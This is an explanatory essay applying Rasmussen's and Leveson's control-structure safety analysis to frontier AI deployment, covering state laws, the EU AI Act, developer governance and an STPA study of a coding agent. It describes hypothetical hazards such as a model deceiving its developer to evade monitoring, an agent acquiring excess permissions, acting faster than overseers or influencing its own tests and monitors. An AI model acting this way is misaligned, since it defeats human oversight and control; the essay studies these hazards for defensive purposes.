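# Modelling frontier AI deployment as a layered sociotechnical control structure

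## What does it mean to treat safety as a control problem?

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines whose joint behaviour determines whether an operation is safe. Safety engineers who study chemical plants, ships and aircraft often describe such a system as a control structure, which maps who constrains whom, by which actions, and what information comes back. In shipping, for example, legislators constrain companies, companies constrain crews, crews steer ships, and reports travel the other way. Safety then means continually keeping an operation within limits, much as a thermostat keeps a room within a range of temperatures, and an accident means that control failed somewhere. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the American engineer Nancy Leveson did much to develop the approach, mainly for physical hazards. Researchers have since begun to apply it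 to artificial intelligence, where the layers are regulators, the companies that build and sell AI models, the users, and the models themselves.

### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow door open. *Ro Ro passenger ferry safety*, a case study by Kuo and Vassalos for the Royal Academy of Engineering, lists about 460 passengers and 80 crew on board. The sea was calm. The crew member who should have closed the door was asleep, the bow sat low in the water, and the ship sped up to 14 knots and turned to port. The vehicle deck on a roll-on/roll-off ferry is one open space, so even a small amount of water on it can stop the ship from righting itself. The Herald capsized four minutes after leaving the harbour. The British government's page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free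 Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the formal investigation had confirmed that September.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traces the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise beyond the crewman who overslept, to vessel design, harbour design, cargo and passenger handling, traffic scheduling and ship operation. The ship's stability was affected by the weight of equipment a shipyard had added, by truck companies' routines that produced excess loads, and by the ferry sometimes carrying too many passengers. Operations managers had also transferred the Herald to the Zeebrugge route, and the docking procedure had changed. Rasmussen also includes time pressure, standing orders, the captain's planning, the crew's working patterns and rules of thumb that he labels unsafe.

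In Rasmussen's account, these people were all trying to be cost-effective at their own jobs, and none of them could judge how much safety margin the others had already used up. An overloaded lorry is a minor problem on a ship with stability to spare, and so is a hurried departure if somebody checks the door.

Rasmussen also argues that if the crew had avoided this trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident at some other time. Nobody can test that claim on a single ship, and anyone who draws such a tree after a disaster already knows which decisions belong on it. Rasmussen recognises this problem, noting that an investigator can easily pick out the dangerous combination of decisions afterwards, while people in separate departments, busy with daily operations, very likely cannot see it. The practical question is who could have seen it beforehand, and from what information.

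### Levels of authority

Rasmussen approaches that problem by arranging the decision-makers in levels above the hazardous process, such as a reactor, a ship or a road tanker. Each level acts on the one below and depends on its reports.

| Level | Passes down | Receives from below |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Regulators and industry associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
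| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions on the process | Observations and data |

Instructions become more detailed as they pass down the levels. A legislature weighs safety against employment and trade. Regulators and associations turn the result into rules for particular kinds of workplace, and a company has to interpret those rules for its own equipment. The top level also faces pressure from public opinion, the middle from markets and finance, and the bottom from technology that changes faster than management does, and much faster than law.

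The delays can be long. According to Rasmussen, American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. Kuo and Vassalos point out that the ferry rules of 1987 took no account of water on the vehicle deck. Requirements covering it came into force only after another ferry, the Estonia, capsized in the Baltic in 1994. The deaths at Zeebrugge also led to a campaign for a British law on corporate manslaughter, which Parliament passed twenty years later, in 2007. Another response, the creation of the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, came sooner. The manslaughter law added a constraint on company boards from the level above, and the investigation branch added a channel for passing information up the levels.

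A control structure can include all the necessary bodies and still fail because the links between them don't work. Rasmussen mapped twelve such failures in shipping, using studies of supertanker and roll-on/roll-off ferry accidents. Shipowners are meant to be constrained by the underwriters who insure ships and the classification societies that inspect them against technical standards. In the map, however, owners influence the classification societies, and the two co-operate without adequately informing legislators. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition also neutralised both the underwriters and the national administrations.

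The problems in the lower half of the map are more mundane. Classifiers communicate poorly with designers. Designers and shipyards rely on established practice while ships are changing quickly, and the captain gets too little guidance and has to learn by doing. These entries are an expert's brief diagnoses and include no measurement of how often any link failed, but they show the kind of fault that a list of responsible bodies would not.

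### Inside one control loop

Every link between two levels is, in principle, a control loop. For example, when an operator fills a tank with solvent, the operator is the controller and the solvent in the tank is the controlled process. The control action is opening or closing the inlet valve. The valve is the actuator, the device that turns a decision into a physical change. A gauge is the sensor, and its reading is the feedback. Disturbances come from outside, such as when a pump upstream speeds up. The operator also has a process model, a set of beliefs about how full the tank is, whether the valve is open, and how quickly the level is rising.

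Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), takes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby four conditions that any controller must meet. It must have a goal, such as keeping the level in a tank between two marks, and it must be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and find out what state it is in. The tank can overflow because a jammed valve prevents the operator from acting or because a broken gauge prevents the operator from seeing the level. Delay can also cause an overflow, since the valve takes time to respond, the level takes time to change, and an operator who reads the gauge once an hour is using outdated information.

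Many accidents begin when a controller's process model, its beliefs about the system, differs from the facts. Leveson's example is a feedback fault at several plants, including the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island. Engineers had wired the valve indicator to show that power had reached the valve, but operators read it as showing that the valve had moved. The Herald had a similar fault. The crew could not readily see whether the bow door was shut, so the captain had to rely on an assumption.

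Automation gives people a further model to maintain, because someone who supervises a machine that runs a process needs correct beliefs about both the machine and the process. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. One of them typed R, but in the flight computer's database that letter stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains.

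Three further terms define the purpose of this control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis that grew out of Leveson's model, defines a *loss* as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Losses include death and injury, and may include pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold to keep the system out of the hazard, and analysts usually derive it by stating the opposite of the hazard. For the solvent tank, the loss is injury to people, the hazard is that the plant releases solvent, and the constraint is that solvent must stay inside the plant's vessels. A further constraint is that if solvent escapes, the staff must detect and contain it before it reaches anyone.

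Separating losses from hazards helps engineers focus on what they can control. Plant engineers can control whether solvent escapes, but not the wind or who is walking past the fence. A release is still a hazard when the wind blows it harmlessly out to sea, and engineers can learn from it about the plant's controls.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson built an accident model on these loops and called it STAMP, for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its central claim is that accidents happen when a control structure does not enforce the safety constraints on a system's design and operation. This can happen when a part breaks, but also when parts that all work as intended combine into a hazardous state.

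Leveson's main example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did exactly that. It happened to have just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents were released into the atmosphere.

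Every component, including the relief valve, had worked as designed, so more reliable components would not have changed the result. The design lacked a constraint that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst flows into the reactor. To enforce it, the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in similar terms. Sensors on the landing legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

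One could fairly object that the specification failed in both cases. Leveson would probably agree, and would say that the specification is the place to look. But a specification has no failure rate, and a second computer running the same specification would have frozen the same controls.

A more awkward objection is that STAMP's claim is close to true by definition. After any accident, an analyst can name a constraint that would have prevented it and say that nobody enforced it. Leveson presents the model as a hypothesis about what is useful for analysing accidents, and usefulness is the reasonable standard to judge it by. The model meets that standard if analysts can use it to find the missing constraint before an accident happens.

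STAMP also extends Rasmussen's model in a way that matters for AI. His levels describe a system already in operation. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, each with its own managers and regulators, and with communication channels between them. Because neither an aircraft manufacturer nor an airline can make flying safe alone, the manufacturer has to tell airlines what its safety analysis assumed about how they would fly the aircraft, and airlines have to tell the manufacturer how the aircraft performs in service.

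### What to ask of a controller

Once analysts have identified the controllers of a hazard, from minister to deckhand, Rasmussen wants them to ask what each controller's objectives are, what information they have about the actual state of affairs, and what they are able to do. He adds a question about commitment, because someone who could control a hazard may still not do so.

Objectives have to reach people in a form they can act on, but many of the criteria that govern a workplace are unwritten habits. People also need information they can compare with their objectives. A ferry scheduler who is told to run the ships safely and on time, but receives only departure times, can judge only whether they are on time. Rasmussen states this as a rule of engineering: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Ability includes know-how as well as formal power, including a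 sense of which adjustments the process will respond to. Commitment depends partly on money, such as whether managers will pay to maintain defences, and partly on whether anything in people's ordinary work prompts them to think about risk.

Information matters so much because of the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) illustrates this by comparing a conventional artillery shell with a target-seeking missile. The gunner calculates the shell's path in advance, allowing for distance and wind, and cannot change it after firing, so the control is open-loop. The missile observes its target and keeps correcting its course, so the control is closed-loop and can cope with a target that moves. A detailed safety rule resembles the shell because its drafters have to foresee the conditions it will meet. Where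 technology moves quickly, regulators have tended to switch to general goals. American employers, for example, have a "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognised deadly hazards, but can choose how to do so. Setting goals shortens the delay but leaves a great deal to the company, and regulators have typically responded by demanding documents that show how the company is meeting the goal. Without such reports, a goal-based rule is still open-loop control, and it is less specific than a detailed rule.

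Rasmussen also warned that analysts can answer these questions only for a particular type of hazard, not for industry in general, because hazards differ in what it takes to control them. A building firm can count its many small injuries and see whether the number falls. Airlines and railways have improved largely by studying their latest crash. A nuclear plant can do neither, since society will not accept the accidents it would have to learn from, so its engineers must predict how an accident would unfold and build independent defences in advance. Frontier AI does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Some of its harms are frequent and small, while others would be rare, severe and without precedent, and nobody has a model that predicts them as well as reactor engineers can predict nuclear accidents. Lessons from ferries can therefore suggest where to look in an AI company, but analysts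 still have to study the company itself.

### Authorities and barriers

People in many industries also talk about "layers" of safety in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. The best-known version is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which defences are slices of cheese standing one behind another between a danger and its victims. The holes are weaknesses, and an accident happens when they line up. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure bursts the tank, and fragments fly. Engineers can put a barrier at each step, such as a protective coating, thicker metal, or a screen to catch the fragments.

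In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each slice is a barrier between the danger and the victim. Rasmussen's levels are levels of authority, and each acts on the one below. A regulator, for example, acts on the company, which decides how many barriers to install and whether to maintain them. Levels of authority are therefore useless unless they are connected, whereas barriers work best when they are independent of one another. Leveson and Thomas treat the Swiss cheese model as just another chain of failures, which is a little harsh, since Reason counted management decisions among the holes. But the model doesn't show who can fix a hole or how that person would learn about it.

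Rasmussen observes that when one of several barriers lapses, nothing visible happens because the others still hold. People under pressure to save money can therefore let barriers decay for years without noticing. If a single budget pays for all the barriers, one cut can weaken them all, and they are no longer independent, as the engineers' calculations assumed. Someone with authority over the budget has to receive reports on the state of the barriers, since adding another barrier does little to address these problems.

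### Control, and the terms for AI

"Control" has a broader meaning in safety engineering than in AI research, where *AI control* is a research programme on safeguards that should keep working even if a model deliberately acts against the people running it. One such safeguard is having a second, trusted model check its actions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), which applies Leveson's lessons to AI, counts as control the work of operators and automation, design constraints, the rules of organisations and governments, and even a culture in which staff report problems. This broader meaning implies nothing about the model's intentions. A monitoring scheme from the AI control programme would be one loop in the larger structure. Analysing the whole structure would also involve questions that the scheme leaves open, such as who reads the alerts and whether that person can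 stop anything.

In Dobbe's own example, engineers may adjust a system that predicts crime until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. If the police who use it still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the records of those arrests may become training data for the next version. The fault is in a feedback loop that includes the police, rather than in the model itself, so no test of the model alone would find it.

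Four terms describe the parties in such loops. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *developer* is the organisation that trains it, the *deployer* puts it into a product or process, and the *user* is the person who works with the result. If a firm builds record-keeping software on another company's model and sells it to a hospital, the company that trained the model is the developer, the firm and the hospital share the deployer's role, and a nurse who works with the software is the user. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once, as when a developer's own engineers use its newest model to write code. The model is part of the process the nurse controls when it drafts a note for the nurse to check, but it is a controller when it orders supplies by itself, and Rasmussen's questions about objectives, information and ability then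 apply to it as well.

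## Who controls what when a frontier model is deployed?

A hospital that buys record-keeping software running on a frontier model is near the bottom of a long chain of authority. Legislators pass statutes, agencies enforce them, and owners choose the directors who oversee the model's developer. The developer's executives and safety staff decide which safeguards the model needs. The software firm and the hospital decide which records it may open, and a nurse accepts or rejects its drafts. As of December 2026, the control structure in the United States and the European Union looks roughly like this:

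| Layer | Control actions | Feedback | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Statutes, penalties, agency budgets | Yearly incident summaries from agencies | About a year |
| Regulators and standards bodies | Rules, demands for documents, lawsuits, fines; in the EU, orders to correct a model | Incident reports, risk summaries, published frameworks | 1 to 15 days for incidents, three months for summaries |
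| Owners and boards | Electing directors, appointing executives | Reports from executives, committees and staff | Three months to a year |
| Executives and safety staff | Capability thresholds, safeguards, decisions to release or halt | Capability tests, monitoring alerts, staff reports | Minutes to hours for alerts, longer between tests |
| Deployers | Choice of task, permissions, instructions, withdrawal | Usage logs, complaints, notices from the developer | Varies with product and contract |
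| Users | Requests, approvals, interruptions | The model's answers and visible actions | Seconds, or until somebody checks |
| Model with its tools | Commands, code changes, messages, orders | Results that its tools return | Seconds |

Higher layers react much more slowly than lower ones. A model can run a command in a second, its developer's monitors may take half an hour to flag it, and legislators may read about the result a year later in an anonymised summary. Slowness is reasonable at the top, since legislatures shouldn't approve individual commands, but it means each layer has to keep the operation safe by itself until the layer above can react.

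### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and much of the wording is the same. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Skadden, explains that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

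The laws concern *catastrophic risk*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover smaller and more frequent harms.

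| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
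| Summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly by default | Quarterly by default | Quarterly by default |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| First yearly summary for legislators | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Of the three, only California's law is in force so far. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. All three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CounselStack, a legal database, reproduces California's version of these reporting rules.

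The quarterly summaries cover *internal deployment*, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the company has released it. The New York and Illinois laws count a model as "deployed" only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Without the summaries, an agency might learn little about a powerful unreleased model until something went wrong.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York law define a reportable incident narrowly, and both list the same four kinds. Three are what safety engineers call losses: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), death or injury after loss of control of a model, and harm from any catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a hazard, which a developer has to report even if nobody has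 been hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The frontier laws name the risks to manage but let each developer decide how much risk is too much. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer has to write, publish and follow its own framework, and in New York and Illinois the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to follow it. In effect, the state enforces limits that the company chose. This arrangement leaves more to the company than even the "general duty" of American employers, which at least sets a goal.

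The penalties are modest. In both states the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company in the "large developer" class, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may well deter developers more than the fines do.

Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines compliance with the law and the developer's framework,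 so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

Auditors of AI companies have few technical standards comparable to those that classification societies use for ships. The state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI.

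The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. The duties on developers began to apply in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office now enforces these duties and can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct or reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The New York and Illinois laws do not give their agencies comparable power to examine a model or order changes to it, so those agencies depend on what developers and auditors send them.

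A code of practice adds detail for developers that sign it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a passage that commits signatories to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so the company knows in advance what threshold to watch for. It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people to check such work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

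These laws arrived quickly compared with the six to ten years that Rasmussen gave for detailed American rules. California's took effect three months after the governor signed it, and the audits in Illinois will start about eighteen months after its law was signed. This is probably partly because the states left out the detailed rules.

### Who chooses the people in charge

Regulators act on a company, but the company's owners decide who runs it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to describe its arrangements publicly when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November.

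*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and shareholders elect the other three. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote. The founders can therefore fill those three seats without anyone else's support if most of them agree. If most of them don't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

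The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

This structure protects the directors from investors who might want faster releases, but it also prevents ordinary shareholders from replacing the trustees and founders if they misjudge a risk. Financial obligations also put pressure on the company. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling access to its models, whoever elects its board. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when the company can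 draw some of its financing, though Zinner cautions that these rights are no evidence that suppliers have put pressure on Anthropic.

Electing directors is a powerful but blunt control action, and directors need information to do much with their position. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, notes that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the board before the share sale.

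Starting in 2027, Illinois law will give employees who work on critical safety risks at large developers a way to report dangers anonymously within the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A warning that managers have ignored should reach the board within about three months, which is slow for a model already in use but better than an informal route that depends on those same managers.

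### What a safety framework contains

The main control document below the board is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. Four more joined them, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. The state laws are now making this voluntary practice mandatory for the largest developers.

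Most frameworks link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR examined, a model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, such as by helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model has "Critical" capability if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

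In the terms of a control loop, the capability threshold is the mark on the tank and the test is the gauge. Safeguards and the decision to halt are the valves. METR's comparison shows that not every company has all of these parts:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
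| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full capability in tests | 7 |

The bottom row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if a capability test underestimates a model, the safeguards that depend on the test will be too weak even if everyone follows the framework. The count measures commitments rather than the quality of the testing, since a company may test thoroughly without promising to.

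Frameworks also differ in how firmly they are worded. In its framework, Meta said it "will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A law that punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks adds force to Meta's wording but almost none to xAI's. It also gives cautious legal departments a reason to prefer wording like xAI's, so changes between versions of a framework are worth watching.

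A framework should also make clear who can act. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents do not name important controllers, including whoever has the authority to pause a model.

### Deployers, users and the model's tools

The state laws place their duties on developers, so they require nothing of the hospital in the example. In the EU, new transparency rules began to apply in August 2026 to help people tell when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content. The heavier rules for high-risk systems will come later. The consultancy EY gives December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and education, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

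For now, a deployer controls a model mostly by configuring it. The hospital can restrict the software to one ward's records, require a nurse to sign each note, or switch the software off. The hospital can also read usage logs and listen to complaints from staff, but it learns about the developer's safety tests only from a published summary and whatever its supplier passes on.

A nurse controls the model through requests and approvals and sees the results on the screen. This feedback loop is fast, but it works only if the nurse can recognize a wrong note and has time to check. A nurse who suspects something much more serious could use the reporting channels that all three state laws open to the public. Agencies must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

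At the lowest layer, the model acts through its tools. Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic developer that uses a model to write the company's own code, and reconstructed the likely safeguards from public documents. In their scenario, people ordinarily review the model's code before it enters the company's systems, and a person usually has to approve any command outside a permitted list. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity, and people examine a minority of cases in depth. The researchers question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast a model can act. An alarm raised after that long can only help limit or reverse damage that earlier review might have prevented.

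### From a capability test to a revised framework

One loop runs through most of these layers. Suppose a large American developer is preparing a new model in January 2027, after the RAISE Act and parts of the Illinois law have taken effect.

Safety staff first test the model and compare the results with the framework's thresholds, such as the one for help with cyberattacks. The results become part of the company's process model, its beliefs about what the AI can do. Executives then decide on safeguards. Under a framework like OpenAI's, a model above the "High" threshold is not released until the company itself judges the safeguards sufficient. The state laws do not require an agency to approve the release.

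The developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may publish the report when it releases the model, so an agency might learn about the risks no earlier than the public. An aircraft regulator, by contrast, certifies a new design before any aircraft of that design carries passengers.

After release, the company monitors how the model behaves. For example, at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February, staff might learn enough to reasonably believe that the model has deceived them to evade monitoring, and that this materially increases catastrophic risk. The company would then have to report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by 16 February if that Monday counts as the day of discovery.

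Agencies then review the report. The laws allow them to pass it on to other authorities but don't require it. Otherwise, legislators hear about the incident through the yearly summaries, which combine incidents and remove names. After the incident, California's next summary and New York's first would be due in January 2028, and Illinois's first by January 2029. News that reached the agencies in three days could thus take eleven months to reach legislators in California and New York, and nearly two years to reach those in Illinois.

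Meanwhile, the developer has to work out what went wrong. The test may have missed an ability, or it may have been accurate and the safeguard too weak. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, New York requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even without such a change, it must review the framework at least once a year. No agency has to approve the revision, and a developer could respond to the same incident by lowering or raising a threshold. Outsiders could read the published justification, but they could compare it with the incident only if they knew about the incident, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

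### How this differs from a chemical plant

A frontier model can be both a controlled process and a controller, whereas solvent in a tank is only a controlled process. Such double roles are common (a plant manager takes orders from above and gives them below), but a frontier model is unusual in how much of its own control structure it can affect. Carlucci and colleagues consider models that can change their developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and test them. Some models also help with monitoring, and a model that writes code for its own monitoring system can change what that system measures, by mistake as easily as on purpose.

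Human code review, the usual defence, examines one change at a time, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that such checks can miss the combined effect of many acceptable changes. They warn that a company could gradually lose control of its own systems. An analyst drawing the control structure therefore has to place the model both at the bottom, as the thing under control, and in any higher loop where it does some of the controlling.

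One firm may be both developer and deployer. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines have to exchange safety information across company boundaries, but when an AI company sells its own chatbot or uses its newest model internally, this exchange happens inside one firm. The people who tested the model can see how customers use it, and the company can withdraw it without negotiating with anyone. But there is no separate deployer with a commercial reason to ask awkward questions about the tests, and the executives who judge the risk are also responsible for sales.

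Since July 2026, the EU's AI Office has been solely responsible for overseeing an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Other AI systems generally fall to national authorities, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a hospital uses an assistant made by the model's developer, one office can trace a fault from the product to the model. If it buys a similar assistant from an independent firm, a national authority oversees the product and the AI Office oversees the model, so the two have to share information.

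There is also no single authority at the top, because several regulators can oversee the same developer and none is in charge of the others. Unlike a chemical plant, which answers mainly to the regulators where it is located, a model can have users everywhere. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world. The developer in the example above would report one incident to three states on two timetables, and might also have to deal with the AI Office in Brussels.

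The American federal government could take the top position in the control structure, but these state laws do not put it there. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers. Under the state laws, a state can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits.

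Several authorities can still impose a consistent constraint. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws effectively create a national standard, since developers will offer the same models nationwide. A company may well find it simplest to prepare every report within 72 hours. Frontier AI resembles shipping more than chemical processing in this respect, because ships also move between jurisdictions. But shipowners can register a vessel in a country with lenient inspectors. AI developers are less able to choose a lenient jurisdiction, because the state laws apply wherever a model has users, regardless of where the company is headquartered.

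## How are unsafe control actions found?

A map of authority shows who can act on a frontier model. Analysts can work out in advance how those actions could go wrong by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the procedure in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Its four steps are to list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for what might cause that.

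Carlucci and colleagues applied these steps to the coding agent at their generic developer to find out how staff could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A real developer could use the results as a checklist.

### Losses and hazards

The analysis starts from six losses. The company could lose confidential information, its adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, its reputation, revenue, its legal standing, or human control over its infrastructure and code. The researchers concentrate on the loss of confidential information and the loss of human control.

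All six are losses to the developer, so deaths and damage outside the company don't appear on the list. Carlucci and colleagues treat those as losses to society, a stakeholder one level up, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. This keeps the work manageable, but a regulator would start from different losses and might care most about a hazard that does the company little harm.

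The researchers then identify eight hazards, and turn each one round to get a safety constraint:

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | Permissions stay at the minimum for the current task |
| The agent's work enters the codebase without effective independent checks | Independent verification comes first |
| Only automated filters see important monitoring data before it reaches a person | People can get at the unfiltered data |
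| Safeguards don't match the model's real capabilities or autonomy | Safeguards match or exceed them at all times |
| The agent works on problems beyond its validated range | The company defines that range and enforces it |
| The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene | Oversight keeps pace with any safety-relevant action |
| The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | The company maintains these independently of the agent |
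| Technical dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Rollback and shutdown are possible at any point |

Each hazard also has two backup constraints, one for when the hazard has arisen and one for when it has already caused a loss. For example, if an agent has excess permissions, the company must notice and revoke them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them, the company must undo what the agent did, including removing any accounts it created. Backup constraints are easy to forget because a team may write a rule without planning what to do when somebody breaks it.

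### The control structure

The diagram for this company has only three controllers: a software engineer, a safety and security team, and the AI agent. The engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or stop it. The safety team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system.

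This coarse picture folds code review, automated monitors and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach) into the larger loops, and leaves out executives, directors and regulators. Carlucci and colleagues simplified it deliberately because a full diagram would have been too dense for an exploratory study. As a result, the analysis can show that feedback to the safety team might be late, but not which filter or queue would delay it. A developer with access to its own systems could break the loops down further and repeat the remaining steps.

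### Four ways to be unsafe

An *unsafe control action* is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. In STPA, there are four types. A controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or keep an action going for the wrong length of time.

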